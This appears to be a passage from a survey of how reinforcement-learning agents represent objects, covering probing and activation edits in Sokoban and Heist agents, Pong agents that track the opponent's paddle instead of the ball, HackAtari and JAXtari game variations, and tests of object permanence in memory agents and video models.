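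This network has channels that track the cheese even in places where it never appeared during training, and editing those channels redirects the agent. That meets the detection condition and part of the separation condition. The experiments did not change the cheese's appearance, so the channels might respond to anything yellow. The evidence that the agent uses the channels is good but covers only its choice of action. If an edit also raised the critic's value estimate near the location where it falsely indicated cheese, that would be a stronger sign that the channels represent the cheese itself.

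### Planned moves in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked in a Sokoban agent's network for information about where the agent and the boxes would go next, which the current observation does not show directly. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for simulating the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, each arranged as an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 activations per square. The agent runs through these layers three times before every move.

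For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted it would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the five scores.

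A probe that received only the 32 activations for a square in the third layer averaged about 0.85 for the agent's approach and 0.87 for the box's push. The control probe, which received the contents of the same square on the board, averaged 0.23 and 0.25. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the recurrent layers can bring information to a square from all over the board. When the control received the 3 × 3 area around the square, its averages rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the 0.90 and 0.94 for activations from the same area. The activation probes' scores also increased during training, so the architecture alone does not explain them.

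Probing can also give negative results. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the raw-input control, although they had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares. The agent seems to store its plan as routes on the board rather than as a list of moves.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers used the probes' own weights. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for the answer $k$, adding it to the activations $g_{x,y}$ for a square makes that answer more likely:

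$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and made rotated and reflected copies until they had 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random vectors of similar length:

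| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often. Their success rate varied widely between sets (the standard deviation in the third layer was 38 percentage points), so some sets must have worked in many of the levels. This may be because any disturbance to the squares on the short route can make the agent avoid them. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The result for boxes in the third layer is therefore the most convincing, even though its success rate is lower.

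The edits can also help the agent. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. The agent blocked the corridor in every level by pushing the box onto the target too early. It solved most of the levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave it more time to compute. Adding the vectors for the correct plan let it solve levels without the extra time. An edit that only damaged the network would be very unlikely to improve the agent's play in this way.

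### What the Sokoban agent received

These results are among the clearest cases of a trained agent using an internal variable in the way its apparent content would suggest. But this agent's input was an 8 × 8 × 7 array, not an image, and the pictures in the paper are only for human readers. The array has seven numbers for each square, one for each thing the square can contain (a wall, empty floor, a target, a box, a box on a target, the keeper, or the keeper on a target).

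Because the input marked every box as a box, the agent didn't have to work out which pixels belong to a box, or that two boxes are the same kind of thing. It also couldn't confuse a box with a similar background pattern, so the test of appearance doesn't apply. The experiment supports the claim that reward can teach a network to plan with objects it is given, but not that reward can teach it to find objects in pixels.

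Even the planning variables are about squares, not individual boxes. They indicate that the agent will push a box left off a given square, but not which box. An agent that kept track of each box would need something more, such as a variable that moved across the board with the box. Training the same network on images and repeating both experiments would show how much depends on the input format.

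### Keys in Heist and sparse autoencoders

The Heist agent saw images and had several objects to choose from. Adding a constant to a layer's activations changed which key it collected first, but it was unclear why. Further experiments on the same network suggest that its activations mark places the agent has yet to visit.

Some channels were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that held uncollected objects, and rose to near zero in each part once the agent had collected its object. The experimenters set these activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. They then shuffled the keys and the gem between the arms. The agent still avoided the arms where the activations were zero, whichever object was there. If the activations had represented the green key, the effect should have moved with that key.

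This also helps to explain the effect of the constant. Raising the whole layer makes its activations resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key and should go for the green one. The explanation is incomplete, because lowering the layer often sent the agent to the red key, which normally comes last.

Linear probes alone would have given a different impression. In the second to fourth convolutional layers, they identified the agent's next target with 97% to 99% accuracy. Because the keys always came in the same order, a probe can predict the next target from the agent's progress. In the first layer, the probe did no better than chance, but this again doesn't show that the information was missing. The keys still in the picture determine the next target, and single channels in that layer could identify blue keys.

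A possible objection is that separate key features exist but are mixed together across channels. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies them to robot policies, gives the reason: a network may represent more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations $h$ as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

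$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A typical training objective is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once.

The Heist experimenters trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, but the autoencoders did not learn separate features for the different keys. Changing a single feature could send the agent to several different objects, depending on the value it was set to, and the same was true of single channels. This counts against the objection, though most of the changes that worked needed values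 higher than 99.9% of those in normal play.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the technique to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. The researchers checked the features against concepts such as which shape the agent had selected and which bucket it had chosen. These concepts describe the agent's decision, and the autoencoder's training objective favoured finding them because it also required the features to predict the agent's action probabilities. A feature for "selected square" may therefore represent the choice rather than the square. One could test this by checking whether the feature is also active when a square is on the board but the agent selects something else.

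### Evidence for each condition

Each method bears on some of the four conditions more than others, and the result depends on which frames or levels the researcher uses:

| Evidence | Detection | Separation from correlates | Persistence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Good evidence if it beats the controls on new levels | Only if the test frames show the object without its usual company, or with a changed look | Good evidence if it can read the position of a hidden object that the current frame doesn't reveal | None |
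| Weight edit | Indirect: losing one ability suggests that the deleted feature carried the relevant information | Weak, unless the test levels separate the object from its correlates | Only if the edit removes memory and the agent then fails with hidden objects | Shows that behaviour needs the feature, but leaves its content uncertain |
| Activation edit | Good evidence if the agent responds to the exact position that the edit specifies | Only if the edit has the same effect with and without the correlates | Only if the experimenter makes the edit while the object is hidden | The most direct evidence, if control edits fail and both actor and critic respond |
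| Moved object | Shows that the agent detects the object if its behaviour follows it; if not, the agent may detect it and ignore it | The most direct test for place; for appearance, the experimenter has to redraw the object | Only if the object goes out of view and the agent still acts on its position | Shows that behaviour depends on the object, but not which internal variable is responsible |

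## Relations between objects: Pong, the opponent's paddle and simplified Atari games

Moving the coin in CoinRun tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on the position of one object. In many Atari games, the right action depends on where two objects are relative to each other. A Pong player has to bring the paddle to the height where the ball will arrive, so choosing between up and down requires knowing the paddle's height as well as the ball's. An agent can therefore detect every object on the screen and still learn the wrong relation between them.

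### The opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball

In Atari's version of Pong, the agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a short delay. To measure how closely it follows, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

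By a rough calculation, an agent that copied the height of the opponent's paddle would return most shots. The opponent's height leaves $1 - 0.996^2$, or about 0.8%, of the variance in the ball's height unexplained, so the typical prediction error is about 9% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which the agent's paddle can move, that error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so its centre can be 8 pixels off and still meet the ball. The correlation may be lower when a skilled agent plays, because its steeper shots get past the opponent. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to follow than the ball, since the paddle is larger and the ball flickers.

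Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents exploit this when they trained SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects instead of an image. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distances, and the finished policy is a decision tree. In the Pong frame that the researchers examined, the tree's action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

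An agent trained from pixels has no decision tree to read, so the researchers changed the game. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. These are the results, with ordinary scores given as the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained from pixels | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
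| SCoBot | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot trained without the opponent in its object list | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Human | 14.6 | Not tested |
| Random play | −20.7 | Not tested |

DQN agents that easily beat the opponent in ordinary Pong also failed to return the ball when the opponent was invisible. The third row of the table shows that this was not because the game is too hard without sight of the opponent. After the researchers deleted the opponent from the list, the SCoBot learned to use the ball, and its score in ordinary Pong did not fall.

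Agents also stopped depending on the opponent when they earned extra reward for keeping their paddle close to the ball's height. Ordinary Pong rewards only points, and a random player wins a point only about once every 2,230 steps. The ordinary reward therefore gives an agent little reason to prefer the ball to something that moves with it, such as the opponent's paddle.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test for agents trained from pixels, because a screen with only one paddle is unlike anything in training and a network might fail for that reason alone. In a second version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer predicts the ball's height while the ball travels to the agent. The paddles and ball look the same as in training, and only the relation between them changes. Performance dropped in this version too, which makes reliance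 on the opponent's position a better explanation than an unfamiliar screen.

The shortcut also affects how to interpret the probing results for Pong. A winning agent needs information about the ball's height, but it can get this from the opponent's paddle, so winning doesn't prove that the network represents the ball separately.

### Why importance maps missed it

An importance map, or saliency map, shows how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. Some methods estimate this influence from the gradient, and others blur a small patch and measure how much the output changes. Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for PPO and DQN agents playing ordinary Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch, so they did not reveal a problem.

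A simplified model of the agent shows how this can happen. Suppose that the agent moves its paddle towards a target height that is a weighted average of two other heights:

$$y_{target} = (1-w)\,y_{ball} + w\,y_{opponent}$$

In training, the opponent is nearly always level with the ball, so the target is close to the ball whatever $w$ is. Reward therefore does little to determine $w$. An importance map highlights the ball if $w$ is below 1 and the opponent if $w$ is above 0, so it highlights both for every value in between. Their relative brightness does not reliably indicate $w$, because brightness can also depend on an object's size and contrast and on the method used.

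Suppose an agent moves its paddle to a weighted average of the opponent's height and the ball's, with weight $w$ on the opponent and $1-w$ on the ball. If the opponent stops 40 pixels from the ball's height, the agent's paddle will be $40w$ pixels from it. With $w = 0.25$, that is 10 pixels, so the agent misses even though the ball has three times the opponent's weight. The collapse in performance in the altered games therefore shows that the agents trained from pixels depend on the opponent's paddle, but not that they ignore the ball. The evidence that an agent largely ignored the ball comes from the SCoBot's decision tree. To estimate $w$ for a network, an experimenter could hold the ball's path fixed, place the opponent at different heights, and measure how far the agent's paddle shifts in response.

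In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen argue that any saliency map is a source of hypotheses, which researchers must test by changing the game and checking whether the agent responds as predicted. One of their examples was Breakout, where a good player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sends the ball up behind it. Saliency maps had highlighted the area around the tunnel, which encouraged the belief that agents learn to aim for it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably move with it.

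### Making the games easier

An agent may do worse in an altered game because the game has become harder, which was a problem with some early tests. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained actor-critic agents on Breakout, then raised the paddle slightly or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. The agents' scores fell sharply, and the raised paddle became a standard example of how little such agents understand about the game. But a raised paddle also leaves a little less time to reach the ball, and a wall makes the ball's path more complicated. These changes are small for a person, but the argument that the agents understand little depends on that assumption.

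Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on simplifications, by which they mean variations where people keep or improve their scores. If people find the altered game no harder, extra difficulty can't easily explain why an agent fails. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of over 30 games. The source code of the games isn't public, so the researchers make the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. The variations include these:

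| Game | Ordinary task | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Get a chicken across a road full of moving cars | All the cars stand still |
| Frostbite | Build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes | The floes are lined up and don't move |
| Kangaroo | Climb to a captive joey past monkeys that punch and throw coconuts | There are no monkeys or coconuts |
| Space Invaders | Shoot at invaders from behind shields | The shields are 1 or 3 pixels further to the right |
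| Ms. Pac-Man | Eat all the dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts | The maze has a different layout |

The shields shift so little that people often don't notice. An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and the usual preprocessing shrinks it to 84, so a one-pixel shift on the screen becomes about half a pixel in the agent's input.

The researchers compared six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. To compare scores across games, the researchers calculated the performance change

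$$PC = \frac{(S_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (S_{org} - R_{org})}{|S_{org} - R_{org}|}$$

where $S$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play, in the modified and the original game. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent has become no better than random play. Suppose an agent scores 30 in Freeway and random play scores 0. If the agent scores 12 with the cars stopped and random play still scores 0, the change is −0.6.

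Subtracting the random score can exaggerate an agent's failure when a game gets easier. If random play scored 15 with the cars stopped, an agent that still scored 30 would get a change of −0.5, although its score hadn't fallen. The agent would have failed to benefit from the easier game, but that is a milder failure than a collapse in its score.

### The scores of agents and people

All six algorithms did worse on average when tested on about 30 variations of 17 games (the paper's text gives 30 and a caption gives 32). IMPALA did best and stayed above the level of a human expert on average, but an agent that starts far above that level can lose much of its score and still remain above it. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's learning rule and way of collecting data explain its advantage. It also had a more complex network than the other five, and the comparison can't separate these possible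 causes.

Delfosse and colleagues compared agents with people on 15 games, using one variation of each. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms generally lost more. People improved greatly on 11 games and noticeably on two. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, though the agents lost even more on Ms. Pac-Man.

The participants were recruited from an online platform, were aged 18 to 73, and were not professional players. The paper gives their number as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and the variation for another 15.

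"Simplification" is a loose label for the two exceptions. In the Bank Heist variation, police cars constantly chase the player but successful robberies earn more, so the game could be easier or harder depending on how well someone escapes. In Ms. Pac-Man, people may have learned a safe route through the old maze that no longer worked in the new one, which would mean that they, like the agents, were relying on a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues also consider tiredness a likely cause, since most participants were already doing worse before the maze changed.

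The researchers chose variations on which most agents lost performance and on which they expected people to do well. The figure of 10 games out of 15 therefore shows that many such variations exist, but not how often a typical simplification would hurt an agent's performance. The larger set of variations is better evidence of how often that happens, but it has no matching human scores.

### What the comparison with people can establish

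People had 15 minutes to get used to the variation, whereas the agents couldn't learn from it at all. Someone who at first waited for a stopped car to move could give up after a few seconds and do well for the rest of the session. Counting only each person's first attempt, as D'Amato and Van Sant did with their monkeys, would make the comparison closer.

The agents could also have had 15 minutes of further training, or 13,500 decisions at 60 frames per second and one action every four frames. With a common PPO setting of eight parallel games and 128 steps per round, that is about 13 rounds, compared with nearly 49,000 in the original 200 million frames. This would probably have helped the PPO agent only slightly, but the comparison would then have measured how quickly both learn.

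Practice may also have inflated the human gains, since everyone played the original game first and was more familiar with the controls by the second. Having another group play the original game twice would measure this effect. Practice alone probably doesn't account for the gains, because they were large on most games and any tiredness would have reduced them.

Another objection, also raised in the dispute over how fast DQN learned, is that people already have concepts that no Atari agent has had the chance to learn. This matters less here because the human scores are only needed to show that the altered games are still playable and no harder. If people succeed because they have concepts of cars and roads, that supports the view that such concepts help with simplified games, but it doesn't prove that the agents failed because they lacked them.

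### Failures of vision, failures of strategy

An agent can fail in an altered game even if it has a concept of objects, and a lower score alone doesn't show why it failed. Its early layers may no longer recognise a redrawn car. It may recognise the car but have learned a rule that no longer works. Or it may choose a good route but control the character poorly at the new speed.

In Freeway, the rule "wait until the car has passed" works as long as cars move. An agent with this rule could detect every car correctly and still wait forever beside one that had stopped. Its mistake would come from not having learned that cars can stop, rather than from failing to see them. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

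Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had already found that punching monkeys in Kangaroo earns more points in total than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but it also removes most of what such an agent was trained to do. Its failure to rescue the joey is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because the reward favoured punching monkeys. A person would try the climb because the rescue is the obvious point of the game.

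Giving agents the objects directly can separate failures of vision from other failures. Delfosse and colleagues ran the same 15 variations with several kinds of PPO agent whose input identifies the objects. Some received images with the background removed or with separate layers for different kinds of object, and others received lists of objects with their properties. Changes of colour had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses. The SCoBots, which also receive relations between objects, were the most robust, with losses below 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

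The agents with object input used the same learning algorithm as the ordinary PPO agent and coped with new colours, so the ordinary agent's trouble with colours probably comes from how its network identifies objects. But the agents with object input didn't have to learn that a red car and a blue car are the same kind of thing, because the program that extracted the objects had already done this for them. Their success with colours therefore doesn't show what an agent can learn from reward.

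Difficulty in finding objects among pixels can't fully explain the gameplay failures, however, because an agent whose input identifies every car can still fail when the cars stop. The clearest example is the Pong SCoBot, which received the exact positions of the ball and both paddles, each labelled, and still learned to position its paddle according to the opponent's. Following the ball and following the opponent's paddle almost always worked equally well, so reward didn't distinguish between them, as with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. A better description of the objects doesn't solve this problem unless it leaves out the proxy (here, the opponent's paddle), as it did when the researchers deleted the opponent.

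### A second set of altered games

More recent results come from JAXtari, the rebuilt collection of Atari games. Its makers rewrote the games, so they can change rules and pictures directly, whereas HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, and JAXtari can also move the ladders. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from pixels on 15 of the original games for 10 million steps, then froze the weights and tested the agents on modified versions.

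Performance fell under most of the modifications, including simplifications, and rarely improved. In several games, the agents failed when an object's picture was replaced and the gameplay stayed the same. This is more direct evidence about appearance than the HackAtari colour experiments, because a new picture can change an object's shape as well as its colour. The result suggests that these agents don't meet the separation condition for appearance, although the test is unfair if the new picture changes every visible feature at once.

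Many of the same researchers built HackAtari and JAXtari, so the second set of results is not an independent replication. But it uses different game code and many different modifications, so the earlier losses are unlikely to have been a side effect of overwriting the console's memory.

Some modifications are not fair tests of what an agent has learned, as the *JAXtari* paper acknowledges, because they change the objective or the best strategy. If an experimenter turns a bonus item into a penalty, an agent with frozen weights cannot detect the change and will keep collecting the item. The same modification would be useful if the agent could continue training, because an agent with a single variable for the item should learn to avoid it everywhere sooner than one with separate rules for different parts of the screen.

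Agents can struggle even in an unmodified game if they trained on a different version of it. Delfosse and colleagues explain that they didn't aim for policies to transfer between the original Atari games and the rebuilt ones, because small differences in implementation prevent this. A person would see the same game, with the same ball and paddles. An agent that fails after such a change probably depends on details of the image or timing that have nothing to do with what the objects are or how they relate. A low score in an altered game may therefore reflect this general fragility rather than reliance on a specific proxy.

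The Pong experiments come closest to excluding that explanation, because the researchers had a particular proxy in mind and a decision tree that used it. For the pixel agents, a probe could provide some of the missing evidence. An experimenter could train it to read the ball's height from frames in which the ball and the opponent are at different heights, then apply it while the opponent stands still. If the probe still found the ball when the agent's paddle went to the wrong place, the network would have detected the ball but the policy would have failed to use it. If the probe's estimate followed the opponent instead, the failure would have occurred earlier, because the network's variable never separated the ball from the paddle that follows it.

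## Objects out of view: memory, prediction and permanence

In Pong, nearly everything that matters is on the screen, but in other games an object can pass behind something or leave the frame and still affect what happens next. In CoinRun, for example, an enemy blocked the view of a saw that then killed the character. Psychologists use the term "object permanence" for the understanding that hidden objects still exist. It corresponds to the persistence condition, which a network without memory cannot meet.

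A network with memory can meet the condition, but it need not. The most common kind of memory is a recurrent state, a vector $h_t$ that the network recomputes at each step from its previous value, the last action and the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Suppose a CoinRun character moves back from a coin until the coin leaves the frame. One number in $h_t$ could store the coin's distance from the character. The network would have to update this number whenever the character moved and keep it from fading. After 20 steps, only 12% of the number would be left if the network retained 90% at each step, compared with 82% if it retained 99%. Random initial weights are unlikely to do either task well, so the network has to learn both, and it will do so only if forgetting worsens its performance on the training objective.

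When reward is the only training signal, forgetting a hidden object causes an error only if the object later affects the best action or the critic's prediction of future reward. Even then, the error may come many steps after the object was last in view, and training has to trace it back through all of those steps.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Reward can be enough to teach an agent to remember when a task is impossible without memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but no image and no signal when they hit a wall. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. In unfamiliar houses, they succeeded in 95.1% of episodes. When the researchers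 restricted the memory to the current observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had just completed a trip into a second agent, which they had trained to make the same trip using the copied memory. The second agent took shortcuts. It scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, on a scale where 100% means that every trip succeeds by the shortest path. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same route. The agent given the trained memory scored 13 points higher than both. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the trained memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average,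 compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory.

These agents had learned from reward alone to keep track of things outside their current observation. But walls don't move, so a map of them is simpler than a memory of a rolling ball. The agents also tended to forget detours, which didn't help them reach the goal. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, although these agents received strictly more information. They suspect that sight allowed an easier solution. The same could be true of many agents trained from pixels, which can usually act well on what is in view.

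### What a prediction loss adds

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. DreamerV3, as *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) describes it, trains its actor and critic on sequences that its world model imagines. The model has a recurrent part $h_t$, which it updates from the previous step, and a part $z_t$, which an encoder infers from $h_t$ and the new image. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) gives the objective of the original Dreamer, which can be written as a loss:

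$$L = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\left[-\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + D_{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the current image, and the second, errors in predicting the reward. The third compares two probability distributions over $z_t$, $q$, which the model computes using the new image, and $p$, which it computes without that image. This term is small when the new image is close to what the model predicted.

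The third term encourages the network to remember hidden objects by penalizing it for forgetting them when they reappear. While an object is hidden, the network can reconstruct the images perfectly without remembering it. Suppose a ball falls into one of three cups and later rolls out. If the network has forgotten which cup held the ball, it can do no better than give each a probability of one third, which adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, to the term when the ball appears, whereas a network that remembers adds almost nothing. This difference doesn't depend on whether the ball earns any reward. But if the ball stays hidden until the training sequence ends, remembering it doesn't reduce the term.

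*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with three forms of memory: the recurrent network in DreamerV3, a transformer (a network with direct access to earlier steps), and a state-space model, which updates a running summary by a more structured rule than the recurrent network's.

### Questions about a room the agent has explored

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, compared agents with and without a prediction loss. The agents explored a room from a first-person view and earned 1 point the first time they visited each object. The objects came in 50 shapes and 10 colours. At the end of the episode, a separate decoder received the agent's recurrent state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?" Like a probe, the decoder learned without changing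 the agent. The final image often didn't show the answer, so the decoder had to get it from the agent's memory.

| Source of the answers | All questions | Shape of the object with a given colour | Colour of the object with a given shape | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with the images blanked out | 29% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| Agent trained on reward only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
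| Agent that also learned to recognise future frames | 32% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Agent that also learned to predict future pixels | 60% | 72% | 81% | 59% |
| Agent trained on the questions themselves | 63% | 96% | 81% | 72% |

All the agents that received images explored well, so each had seen the objects in the questions. Larger decoders did not improve the results for the reward-only agent. Training to predict pixels therefore put information about objects into memory that training on reward alone had not. However, a red chair and a blue table earned the same reward, so the reward-only agent had little use for their shapes and colours. It may have remembered which places it had visited, but the questions didn't test this.

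The kind of prediction also made a large difference. The agent in the third row learned to distinguish the true future frame from frames of other episodes, which it could probably do from a few features of the room. The agent in the fourth row had to generate that frame, including each object's shape and colour. Das and colleagues did not edit the memory to test whether the agent used this information.

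### Searching for hidden food

Experimenters can also test memory through behaviour, by hiding food and observing where an agent looks for it. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO agents, DreamerV3 agents and 30 children aged four to seven this way in Animal-AI, a 3D environment that imitates experiments on animals. In the grid task, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and the player has to drop into the same one. In another task, adapted from an experiment with chicks, the food rolls behind a wall, and sometimes the lights go out while it is still rolling. Each task has a control version in which the food stays visible.

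The two tasks rule out different shortcuts. An agent could solve the grid task by going to where it last saw the food, but this fails in the chick task if the lights go out too early. In the chick task, it could often succeed by looking behind the largest wall, but the grid task has no such walls. For comparison, the researchers wrote an agent that approaches visible food and walks around obstacles but remembers nothing. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

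| Player | Grid, food visible | Grid, food hidden | Chick task, food visible | Chick task, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Hand-written agent without memory | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| PPO, trained on basic tasks | 28.3 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 |
| DreamerV3, trained on basic tasks | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| DreamerV3, also trained on all control tasks | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
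| Children | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The fourth row gives the cleanest comparison, because that agent had trained on neither version of the grid task. It did well when the food was visible, but no better than the agent without memory when the food was hidden. Its recurrent state and prediction loss therefore did not give it object permanence. Passing a hidden-food test is also weak evidence of object permanence, since an agent without memory passed almost half of the hidden-food versions of the chick task.

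These results don't show that either algorithm is incapable of learning permanence. The agents trained for only 2 to 10 million steps, compared with 200 million in a standard Procgen run. The DreamerV3 agent trained longest, on tasks that included hidden food, passed only 9.8% of the basic tasks, so it had more general problems. In a third task, food fell into one of three enclosures. No DreamerV3 agent passed more than 6.5% of the versions where the food stayed visible, so their failures when it was hidden are not evidence of poor memory. Voudouris and colleagues also do not state whether their PPO agents had any memory. Without it, those agents could have found hidden food only by searching.

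### Impossible events

Psychologists test infants by showing them impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer than at possible ones. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, adapted this method for networks that predict video. They used a network's total prediction error as the measure of its surprise, and counted the network as correct if the error was larger for the impossible videos than for matching possible ones. They made the impossible videos by rearranging parts of the possible ones, so that both sets contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting an odd image or a sudden jump.

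Their main model, PLATO, represented each frame as a set of object codes and predicted how these would change. A "flat" model of the same capacity used a single code for the whole scene. Neither saw the test events in training. On object persistence, PLATO was right 67.8% of the time and the flat model 51% (chance was 50%). The gap was larger for solidity (71.9% against 50%) and smaller for the way moving objects change direction (72.7% against 69%).

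PLATO had considerable help, because the dataset marked which pixels belonged to each object and which object was which from frame to frame. PLATO did not have to discover that the ball going behind a screen and the ball coming out were the same ball. An untrained PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events, so object codes alone were not enough either. The experiment shows that object codes can help a network learn permanence from prediction, but not that prediction leads a network to form such codes. (World models that divide the scene into slots try to do without the labels.)

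### Video models in 2025 and 2026

Models without object codes have since done much better on tests of this kind. V-JEPA learns from natural videos by predicting features of hidden regions rather than their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that its accuracy on object permanence was 85.7%, 70.7% and 72.1% on three sets of videos. A network therefore does not seem to need object codes to learn permanence from prediction.

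More direct tests of its successor, V-JEPA 2, make this less clear. The model has an encoder, which turns video into features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of hidden regions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, showed it simple rendered scenes with a moving ball, then hid the strip the ball was travelling along. They checked whether the predictor's output was closer to the encoder's features for a video in which the ball continued or for one in which it vanished. For one of the three model sizes tested, the output was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball was hidden, but in none 0.27 seconds later. The other two sizes also stopped predicting the ball within 0.3 seconds. When the ball had stopped moving, the output of the three sizes was closer to the video with the ball in only 13% to 41% of scenes on average. Copying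 the last visible features would have matched that video in at least 97% of scenes.

For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over a ball, a linear probe could tell from the encoder's features for the box whether the ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, found the ball in only 2% of scenes. The predictor seems to fill in a hidden region mainly from its immediate surroundings. When the researchers made the ball visible again at the end of a clip, only the prediction right next to that moment changed.

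A weak trace of the ball remained in the output, so "lost" is a slight exaggeration. The result also depends on how much of the frame is visible. When the researchers hid most of the surroundings too, one size of the model retained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. A smaller version developed a similar memory of moving objects after further training on natural video with the usual kind of mask. So a network trained to predict features can learn object permanence, but won't necessarily do so.

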